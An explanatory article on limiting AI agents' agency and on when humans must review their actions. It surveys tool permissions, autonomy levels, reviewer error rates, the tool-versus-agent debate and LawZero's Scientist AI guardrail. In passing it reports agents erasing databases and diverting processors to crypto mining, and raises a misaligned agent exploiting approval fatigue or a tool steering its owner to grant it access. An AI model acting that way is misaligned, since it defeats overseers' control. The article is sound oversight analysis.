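# Limiting the agency of AI systems and deciding when a human must review their actions

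## What limiting an AI system's agency means

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. A chatbot that explains how to pay an invoice is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when somebody connects it to a bank account. Researchers have not agreed on a definition; this one is close to that in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. Agents spread quickly as commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 and 2025. Serious errors followed. For example, a coding agent from the company Replit erased databases.

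Bounded agency is a design that deliberately limits an AI system's affordances, its pursuit of goals, or both. Affordances are the actions the system can take, given its tools, permissions and access.

### Agency as a matter of degree

LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats agency as a combination of three components, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, lists them as affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale has almost none, since it can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send email and query databases. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it. A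 chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, though it acquires one if its makers give one class double weight. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning from what the system knows.

On this account, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, so a highly intelligent system can still have little agency. LawZero's Scientist AI project aims to build such a system, which would estimate what is true and have no goals of its own.

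How much this improves safety is less clear. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the same account, held that an AI system needs all three properties to escape human control, so eliminating any one would deal with most such risks. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one substantially reduces the risk. The weaker claim fits better with a theory in which these properties come in degrees, because designers rarely eliminate any of them completely. A language model without goals can also acquire them from the software around it.

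*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room ranks low on this profile but still has some agency. The paper also challenges LawZero's hope of separating intelligence from agency, since it holds that acting and observing the results is a central way systems become intelligent. Its example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. This argument concerns how systems learn more than how they are used, so a developer could let a system learn by acting in a simulation and then give it very few tools. The argument poses a greater difficulty for a developer who wants to keep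 goals out of training altogether.

### Four places for a limit

Suppose a small joinery firm gives an AI assistant access to its mailbox and bank account. The assistant answers customers, matches suppliers' invoices to orders, and pays the invoices.

The firm can limit what the assistant can access. It might withhold the payment tool, or configure it to accept only known suppliers and sums below £500. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) call the second option "tool fencing". Its advantage is that the tool rejects a forbidden payment whatever the model attempts. They also describe "write staging", in which the agent produces a draft or pending entry that takes effect only when someone commits it.

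Limits can also apply to what training leads the assistant to pursue. These limits are mostly up to the developer and are harder to inspect. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, which engineers build by wrapping a model in a loop that tells it to keep acting until the task is done, from implicit agency, the drives a model picks up in training without anyone designing them. The firm can see and shorten a loop, but it cannot see a drive. As evidence of implicit agency, LawZero cites a December 2025 report by researchers at Alibaba, whose agent had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. The incident shows behaviour that nobody requested. LawZero interprets it as coming from something like a goal, but acknowledges that other researchers explain such cases differently.

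Running time is simpler to limit. The firm can make the assistant stop after ten minutes, or after twenty steps, until somebody restarts it. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, while the 99.9th percentile had risen in three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. Staufer and colleagues found six office-agent platforms whose agents can start work in response to an event, such as an incoming email, with no human involvement during the task.

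Finally, the firm can set a review threshold, which determines which actions need approval from a person, or a stand-in for one, before they go ahead. For example, it might let the system reply to customers freely but require approval for payments. Commercial products set this threshold differently. Four of the browser agents in the index requested approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments, whereas three agents for software developers requested it before editing files or running commands.

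Tightening one of these limits can make it reasonable to loosen another. Safin and Balta point out that the less a person is involved, the fewer errors that person can correct, so an agent that works alone needs tighter limits on what it can do. For example, an assistant that can only read mail may reasonably run all night without supervision.

Much of what the assistant produces is only advice and does not need a limit of this kind. *From Recommender to Actor* (Rashid, 2026) proposes four criteria for when an output becomes an act. The companion essay, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, restates them as questions: can the system alter anything beyond itself, does it decide how to carry out a request, would the effects be difficult to reverse, and is anything important to people at stake, such as their rights or money? A summary of an invoice does not meet the first criterion. A payment that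 the assistant decided to make meets all four. A payment that the owner specified to the penny does not meet the second, even though money still leaves the account. The criteria therefore work better as a test of how much authority the firm has delegated than of what counts as an action. For setting permissions, any use of a tool that changes something is an action.

### Who watches, and when

People often describe oversight of such actions as keeping a "human in the loop". The phrase is imprecise, partly because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human feedback improves the model.

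A person can oversee an AI system's actions before, during or after they happen. With approval before each action, the assistant does nothing until the owner of the joinery firm approves it. With monitoring, the assistant acts while the owner watches and can interrupt. With review afterwards, the owner reads the log on Friday. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the strengths and weaknesses of similar arrangements: approval is the strongest and slowest, and becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high; monitoring depends on vigilance, which declines over time; and reviewing aggregate performance can handle large volumes but reveals harm to individuals late.

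Human roles in a process also differ in kind. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction by the researchers Baum and Laux between a human whose contribution the process needs to produce any output and a human who stands outside the process and can correct it. Baum and Laux count only the corrective role as proper oversight. An owner who clicks "approve" by habit is a necessary part of the payment process but does not oversee it.

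In practice people mix these arrangements. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, and found that they set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed its work afterwards. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. In Anthropic's usage data, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approval to monitoring, which is plausible, though an interruption shows only that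 the user noticed something.

Human approval of an irreversible action has to come before the action. If the assistant asks only after it has sent the money, the owner is notified but has no control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about irreversible actions in general. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. While a payment is on hold, for example, the assistant can keep answering customers, but it should not tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

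### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) arranges these possibilities on a scale, with each level named after the role that remains for the user. The paper defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capabilities. It also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it uses in a sense close to affordances because agency depends largely on the agent's tools. A program that can only do arithmetic but runs unattended all day has high autonomy and low agency.

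| Level | User's role | What the user does | The firm's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Suggests wording when the owner asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | Drafts routine replies while the owner handles complaints |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads | Plans the month's payments and asks which suppliers come first |
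| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or faces a consequential action | Runs the mailbox and stops for a password or a large payment |
| 5 | Observer | Reads logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Answers and pays everything |

Staufer and colleagues placed the 30 agents they studied on this scale. Chat assistants mostly fell at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to be paused or stopped, while four that act autonomously had no documented way. These findings come from public documents, not tests, so some of the four may have a stop control that their makers never described.

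Most of the difficulty is at level 4. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvals meaningful once users stop paying attention, and whether a misaligned agent could exploit that inattention to get risky actions approved. They also leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An agent that cannot tell has to request approval more often, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried requests degrade the quality of review. The decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue.

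A review threshold can apply to a whole model as well as to a single action, such as a payment. Reviewers then decide whether anyone should use the model at all, and with what safeguards. Feng and colleagues observe that company safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, used the ability to complete certain long tasks autonomously as a threshold for risk. They object that a pass-or-fail test can mislead. If one agent can earn money alone and another can do so after a single click of approval, only the first meets the threshold, although the risks are much the same.

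### Sorting actions and measuring the reviewer

To set a threshold for single actions, the firm needs a way to rank them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers two of the most useful measures. Severity is how much harm an action would do if it were wrong. Reversibility is whether someone can undo its effects, and at what cost. The paper ranks reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Neither measure can replace the other, as *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also stresses. An email that misspells a customer's name can't be unsent but does little harm, while a wrong £40,000 payment could do serious harm but can be reversed if the bank is asked to cancel it within the hour.

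Sources disagree about whether sending an email is reversible. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates notifying a customer as hard to reverse, and a transaction with a cancellation window as partially reversible. Safin and Balta treated an email system in a public office as reversible because its messages went to staff who could correct a misdirected item. Most of the disagreement disappears once the recipient is specified, so a rule that treats all email as one category is too coarse.

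The reviewer, whether a person or another AI model, also makes errors: it can miss harmful actions and block harmless ones. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 actions in a month, of which 10 would be harmful, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the reviewer checks every action, it stops 8 harmful ones and misses 2. It also blocks about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one in seven of the actions it blocks is harmful.

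Now suppose that 100 of the actions are irreversible, including 5 of the harmful ones, and that the reviewer sees only those 100. The reviewer stops 4 harmful actions, misses 1, and wrongly blocks about 5 harmless ones. The other 5 harmful actions go ahead, and the firm has to notice and repair them. But the expected number of irreversible mistakes that get through is the same as before, and the reviewer checks only a tenth as many actions. Severity matters too, because the one missed could be the £40,000 payment. The reduction in work depends heavily on the share of actions that are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that share at only 0.8% of the tool uses it sampled, but nearly half of those tool uses were in software engineering, and the share would be far higher for an assistant that mainly sends emails and payments.

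All of these figures describe one assistant of fixed ability. If the firm replaced it with a much more capable one, would the old limits stay workable, or would the owner lift them one at a time because they block useful work? Could anyone separate routine actions from those that need human review well enough that the reviewer still reads what arrives? Could the person who approves the firm's payments still oversee the assistant effectively once it understands the accounts better than they do?

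## AI that only advises: the tool AI proposal

The strictest limit on an AI system's actions is to let it only display answers. Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued for building even extremely capable AI this way. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he did not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to be an agent pursuing a goal, so it wanted to work out in advance which goals would be safe. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster with this approach above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the result. He thought the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI.

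Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driving to the user, who can change the settings and ask again. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the main alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can always choose to display the action instead of executing it. Karnofsky also saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, since nothing in it is trying to get the advice adopted.

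He distinguished tool AI, which would have no goals of its own, from oracle AI, which only answers questions. Writers at the time usually imagined an oracle as an agent with its own goals, confined so that it could only talk. Such a system might still use its answers to manipulate people.

Karnofsky's original case for tool AI allowed people to remove the human step eventually, so an adviser could become an agent. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it, and people could let the tool skip their review once such recommendations had proved reliable. In a later comment, he described a fuller procedure in which a program prints a plan, people question the program about the plan's effects and adjust it until the plan looks safe, and then they carry out the plan by other means. After enough successes, he wrote, "more automation may be called for".

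### Advice that nobody can check

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on behalf of the Singularity Institute that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted.

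Designers could require the plan to be understandable, but then the program has to choose explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, which is a way of acting on the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

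Karnofsky's answer was to use a fixed display routine that does not try to achieve anything. Today's language models instead generate the advice and the explanation with the same network, after training that rewards answers people rate highly, so his argument that a tool has no reason to mislead is weaker for them than for Google Maps. Yudkowsky's objection still does little to weaken the case for tools over agents, because a plan that nobody can check is no safer when the system carries it out unasked.

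Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). The best plan for reaching a goal makes the best use of the available resources, and the AI itself is one of them. For almost any goal, a sufficiently capable tool might therefore recommend turning the tool into an agent with that goal. If the owner of the joinery firm asked for the cheapest way to keep the accounts in order, the tool might suggest that the owner give it the bank password. It could also recommend a complicated plan that makes it an agent as a side effect, which would be harder to spot.

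Commenters objected that a tool would stop if it were told to do one finite thing and then stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" does not limit what the plan contains. He seems right, but the owner can still refuse to hand over the password. His argument is most worrying when combined with Yudkowsky's, because an owner who cannot understand a plan cannot tell what they would authorise by approving it.

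### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that tool AIs will lose to agents even if the tools work as intended, because agents will be more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a faster step can speed up a whole process. If a person's checks take up a fraction *h* of the total time, no improvement in the AI can make the process more than 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, so improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions.

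The human check also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose the joinery firm's assistant takes nine minutes to prepare a batch of payments and the owner takes one minute to check it. Dropping the check would save 10% of the time, but if a new model prepares the batch in 54 seconds, it would save more than half. The saving is still one minute, which matters little to a firm that pays its suppliers once a day but a great deal to a trading firm that competes on microseconds.

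People can also stop contributing anything useful. In advanced chess, where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Gwern considers the argument about intelligence more important. A system learns and computes better if it can choose which parts of its input to examine, how long to work on a hard case, which examples to learn from and what to try next. Each choice is a small decision problem, so the methods that teach a system to act well can also teach it to make these choices. A system with this freedom should therefore do better even at tasks that only require an answer.

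A program can need far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose it has to find the load at which a shelf bracket fails, on a scale from 0 to 1. With randomly chosen test loads, it needs on the order of 100 tests to locate the failure point to within 1%. If it chooses each load itself, halving the remaining range every time, it needs about seven. The number of tests grows with 1/*ε* when the loads are random, where *ε* is the permitted error, but only with log(1/*ε*) when the program chooses them. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which, like the later AlphaZero, became superhuman by playing against itself.

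These examples use "action" very broadly. One of Gwern's main cases is an attention mechanism, which lets a neural network focus on the relevant parts of its input but gives it no access to anything outside. Gwern's argument is good evidence that AI systems benefit from making choices as they learn and compute, but much weaker evidence that they need outside resources such as a bank account. As with Chai and Railton's argument about learning, a developer could accept it and still withhold tools from the finished system.

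One reply to Gwern is that agents are useful and people will build them, but most of the intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict a fixed body of data. Few other methods, on this view, turn computation into ability as well. For GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, that stage took about 99.9% of the computation, and a small amount of further training turned the result into a chatbot. The figure is out of date, because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The example still shows that a model can acquire a great deal of knowledge and skill before it has acted at all.

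### Many services with narrow tasks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a third possibility besides a single adviser and a single agent. Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, might contain more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, but it would apply this knowledge only to the text it was given and then stop. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents, but none would need an open-ended goal. Because one of the services would develop new services, the whole collection could eventually do anything a general-purpose agent could. Drexler concluded that a general-purpose agent would therefore offer "no compelling value".

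Drexler also suggested that developers could stop an adviser from manipulating its clients by optimising its advice for the results *if the client follows it*, ignoring how likely the client is to do so. Suppose a supplier contract would be worth £1,000 to the joinery firm. The owner accepts it half the time after an honest description and 90% of the time after an exaggerated one. An adviser scored on actual results would average £500 with the honest description and £900 with the exaggerated one. An adviser scored on results given acceptance would get £1,000 either way, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating.

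This removes one incentive to mislead, but it does not answer Armstrong's objection, because a plan to give the adviser more power could still score well. Drexler relied on the bounds on each task to address that problem. He also warned that competition could undermine the scheme, because developers whose success depends on demand will tend to produce advice that appeals to people, whether or not it is good.

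The main objection, as Richard Ngo put it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not divide neatly, and a service that coordinates all the others over long periods would itself look much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), added that in deep learning, systems trained on a whole task had tended to beat systems assembled from hand-designed parts.

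This part of the criticism has largely proved correct. A single language model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions, where Drexler had imagined specialised systems. He later acknowledged that this weakens his argument from complexity and that general agents may be easier to achieve than he had thought. He still holds that a single powerful agent is riskier than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones, and he knows of no persuasive argument that the single agent would be more valuable.

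The two also disagreed about who would eventually make decisions. Drexler expected competition to shift tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and trading, to AI because speed is critical there. He expected people to keep making strategic decisions, because these allow time for thought and because an AI that can make excellent decisions can equally well offer excellent options. Ngo doubted that this would last. Ngo argued that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has a reason to do without the chief executive for the sake of efficiency.

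### What developers built

Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI because practically all software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking for approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about AI products. ChatGPT returned only text when OpenAI released it in 2022, but by the end of 2025 companies were selling the coding, browser and office agents documented in the AI Agent Index. The index covers only agents, so it can't show how much AI use still consists of advice.

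Gwern had considered the idea that a tool might plan like an agent mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. As language models became more capable, developers could make an agent by connecting a model to tools and running it in a loop. These agents still have Karnofsky's separation of calculation from execution, because the model outputs a request to use a tool and ordinary software carries it out. If a person must approve requests before the software carries them out, the agent is again close to an adviser.

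Users often prefer not to approve each action. The Claude Code figures showed that they let the agent run without approvals more often as they gain experience. Convenience is enough to explain that, since people get tired of clicking "approve" whether or not they have competitors. Competition between vendors probably sped up the releases, but the dates alone cannot show by how much, because vendors would also have built agents to meet customer demand.

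People gave the tools more agency themselves, one feature at a time, and Armstrong's mechanism played no visible part. A commenter on his post had asked how to prevent this, when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Drexler's forecast about strategy has been right so far, in that the agents in the index mostly edit files, fill in forms and handle messages. Ngo could reply that the same would be true if strategic decisions were the last ones people handed over to AI.

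This history strongly supports the claim that agents are more useful than advisers for many tasks. Gwern's conclusion that tool AI is unstable goes further, and the evidence for it comes mainly from unusual cases, such as high-frequency trading, which is too fast for a person to follow, and chess, which has a single, clear measure of success on which programs are far better than people. Elsewhere an adviser can still work, especially if decisions are infrequent and a mistake would do much more harm than a delay. The joinery firm could reasonably keep the assistant as an adviser on large payments while letting it answer routine emails on its own.

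### Putting the limit into law

If competition pushes firms to remove people from decisions, a firm that keeps them is at a disadvantage. A law that binds every firm would reduce that disadvantage, and current defenders of tool AI rely on law much more than Karnofsky did. The most prominent is Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines the systems to avoid as those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Tool AI is any system that does not combine all three and remains controllable to a degree that matches its capability. This definition is looser than Karnofsky's, since a narrow system that acts by itself can qualify.

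Aguirre proposes that governments require developers to account for the computation they use, and set hard caps on it for both training and operation. These caps would be feasible to enforce because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved fault. A safe harbour would protect developers of more limited systems from this liability. The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before both development and release. Aguirre expects tool AI would still be an enormous industry under these rules.

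The campaign has continued in 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's May podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), Aguirre argued for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, along with international cooperation and limits on access. The institute also coordinated a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for mandatory shutdown mechanisms in all advanced AI. AI Productivity reports that more than 200 organisations signed it. In September the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. This demand is much narrower than a general preference for tools, and probably easier to write into a rule.

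Ngo's doubts about Drexler apply here too, since he thought it unwise to rely on global coordination to stop people from building unbounded agents. The proposed rules also differ in how directly they address agency. A cap on computation limits how intelligent a system can become and how fast it can run, but a model of modest ability with access to a bank account is still an agent. Liability addresses agency more directly because it depends partly on autonomy. Courts or regulators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough for the safe harbour. A single click of approval would be too little, for the reason Feng and colleagues gave about pass-or-fail tests of autonomy.

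## Limiting goals through training: Scientist AI and MONA

Withholding tools or capping computation limits what a system can do, but not which goals it pursues. Two research groups have tried to limit those goals through training. LawZero wants its Scientist AI to make accurate predictions without pursuing any goals. Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains an agent that pursues goals, but is meant to confine it to plans whose steps make sense to an overseer in advance.

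Both groups object that developers currently train AI systems by rewarding them for the effects of their outputs. If people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, for example, a chatbot learns to flatter. LawZero adds that language models start by learning to imitate human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

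LawZero sketched Scientist AI in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument that it would be safe. The core of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

The Predictor's training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X". Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Suppose the joinery firm receives an email, apparently from a supplier, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. The data would record that an email from this address, on this date, said so. Whether the details really changed is a hidden variable. The system must always consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of the claim, and another is that a fraudster wrote the email.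 A language model trained on such emails learns to write them, including the fraudulent ones, whereas the Predictor is supposed to learn only why people write them.

Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which combines a starting distribution over explanations, called the prior, with the evidence in the data. Suppose that in any month the supplier changes banks with probability 1%, a fraudster impersonates it with probability 0.5%, and either event always produces such an email. If we ignore the tiny chance that both happen, the posterior probability that the change is real is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about two thirds. This answer doesn't depend on what the owner hopes to hear or will do next. For most real questions, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so the Predictor approximates it. A component called the Explainer helps by proposing intermediate statements, to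 which the Predictor also assigns probabilities.

The most distinctive requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers train it on a fixed set of data. They may not use reinforcement learning on outcomes, or choose between saved versions of the network based on the results each one produced in use. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers can add records of what happened to the training data for a later version.

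Accuracy alone would not be enough, because some predictions make themselves true. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% for "up" becomes the true probability. A forecaster with a hidden preference for the number 10 could forecast a 75% chance of "up" whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. Every forecast would be accurate, but the number would still drift to 10. Consequence invariance requires training to treat possible futures symmetrically if the past and the prior give no reason to distinguish them. In this example, training could not favour steering towards 10 over steering towards −10. The protection is incomplete because the symmetry does not exclude a target of zero, which is its own mirror image.

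Outer code, which the paper calls a scaffold, does everything else. It runs searches, uses tools and selects which answers to release, according to criteria that people can read and audit. Of LawZero's three components of agency, the Predictor provides the intelligence, and the outer code contains the affordances and any goals.

### The guardrail as a threshold

The outer code uses the Predictor to check the Predictor's own answers. The designers first describe a harmful event, *H*, in ordinary language. The Predictor then estimates the probability of *H* if the code releases the answer and the probability if the code withholds it. The code converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a chosen amount, α.

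Suppose the joinery firm's owner asks whether the email about the bank details is genuine, and *H* is the firm losing more than £10,000 to fraud this month. If the code withholds the answer, the owner will phone the supplier, and the Predictor puts the probability of *H* at 1%, which is −4.60 in log-odds. If the code releases the answer "two thirds", the owner might pay, and the probability rises to 2%, or −3.89. This difference of about 0.70 exceeds α, set here at 0.5, so the code withholds the answer. An answer to another question that raised the probability from 1% to 1.2% would add only 0.18, so the code would release it.

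In effect, α limits the factor by which one answer may multiply the odds of harm. At 0.5 the limit is a factor of about 1.65, whether the harm starts out rare or common. A rise from 1% to 2% counts the same as a rise from 20% to about 34%, although the second adds more than thirteen times as much probability. The rule has no separate term for severity, so designers have to account for it when they define *H* and choose α. Using the same α for a late invoice and a bankruptcy would make little sense.

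Small increases can also add up. Ten answers that each added 0.18 would together raise the probability from 1% to about 6%, and the code would release all ten. Bengio and colleagues therefore use a second threshold, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, for the system's whole run of answers. They have to assume that even a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would stay within this second threshold, because the rule for single answers does not guarantee it.

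Finally, the rule treats withholding an answer as the safe option. That is reasonable here because a phone call is a small inconvenience, but a system that advises ambulance crews could do harm by giving no answer. The paper leaves such cases for separate analysis. Where withholding is safe, it can also trigger a fallback such as referring the question to a person, which would make α a numerical threshold for human review.

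### The safety bound and what it assumes

A Predictor that underestimated harm at the right moments could let dangerous answers through the guardrail. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*<sub>safe</sub>, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the data contain no evidence of does not count.

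The theorem groups Predictors into bands by training loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. At every stage of training, the probability that the Predictor is dangerous is at most *R* × *C*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at the start, when the network is random. *C* limits how much training can multiply that share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

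The proof is short, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small. The case for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The case for a small *C* is that, under consequence invariance, training contains no signal that favours harmful Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident.

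The paper presents the independence calculation as an illustration, and the theorem does not rely on it. But the intuition behind the theorem is weakest where it assumes independence. The same weights produce every estimate, so a network that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation will probably miss it in most of the 10,000 messages. A single blind spot could then have the same effect as thousands of coordinated errors. If the data contain enough information to recognise the manipulation, the theorem covers this case, but *R* could be far larger than the example suggests. The paper also acknowledges in an appendix that the argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

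In practice, nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly, so Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, although a search that found none would not prove it. The low-loss bands, which matter most for a finished system, would be especially hard to sample because random networks almost never predict well.

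The argument also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer the result, and that training includes enough questions about harm. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, hostile queries, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, acknowledges the main exclusions but concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is too strong, because a guardrail that withholds accurate answers makes the system less useful. The theorem also limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor at every stage of training, however accurate the Predictor is by then, so it does not derive safety from accuracy. A separate result in an appendix does, but only as computation grows without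 limit, and only if the guardrail would be adequate with a perfect Predictor.

### Objections, and the lack of experiments

One objection is that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world easier to predict. The paper replies that training would not reward the Predictor for this, because its training data are fixed before it gives any answers. This reply is convincing for a single training run, but less so for a series of runs in which each version's answers affect the next version's training data. Even then, the current version gets no reward for influencing its successor.

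A harder objection is that a network's outputs need not reflect what it represents internally. It might contain the information that a plan is dangerous and still output a low probability of harm. The Explainer partly addresses this, because training penalises reasons and conclusions whose probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues accept that this does not cover beliefs that the network cannot express in language. They argue that such a hidden process would still have to cause a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, so the argument again depends on the size of *R*.

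It is also unclear whether the Predictor would understand "X is true" outside science and mathematics, since nearly all text about politics or personal life consists of claims. The paper assumes that when many people independently make the same claim, the simplest explanation is that it is true. This will often be right, but a popular myth also has a simple explanation, which is that people repeat each other. The paper proposes testing the assumption, for example by checking whether the Predictor answers paraphrases and translations of the same question consistently.

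Chai and Railton raise a more basic challenge from outside LawZero, arguing that systems become intelligent largely by acting and observing the results. The paper responds to this kind of objection by proposing that outer code choose experiments and gather information. The Predictor could then learn from the results, but not from rewards for its own success in the world. The paper argues that the relabelled data contain everything a language model needs to predict text, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether a system trained this way could match one that learns by trial and error.

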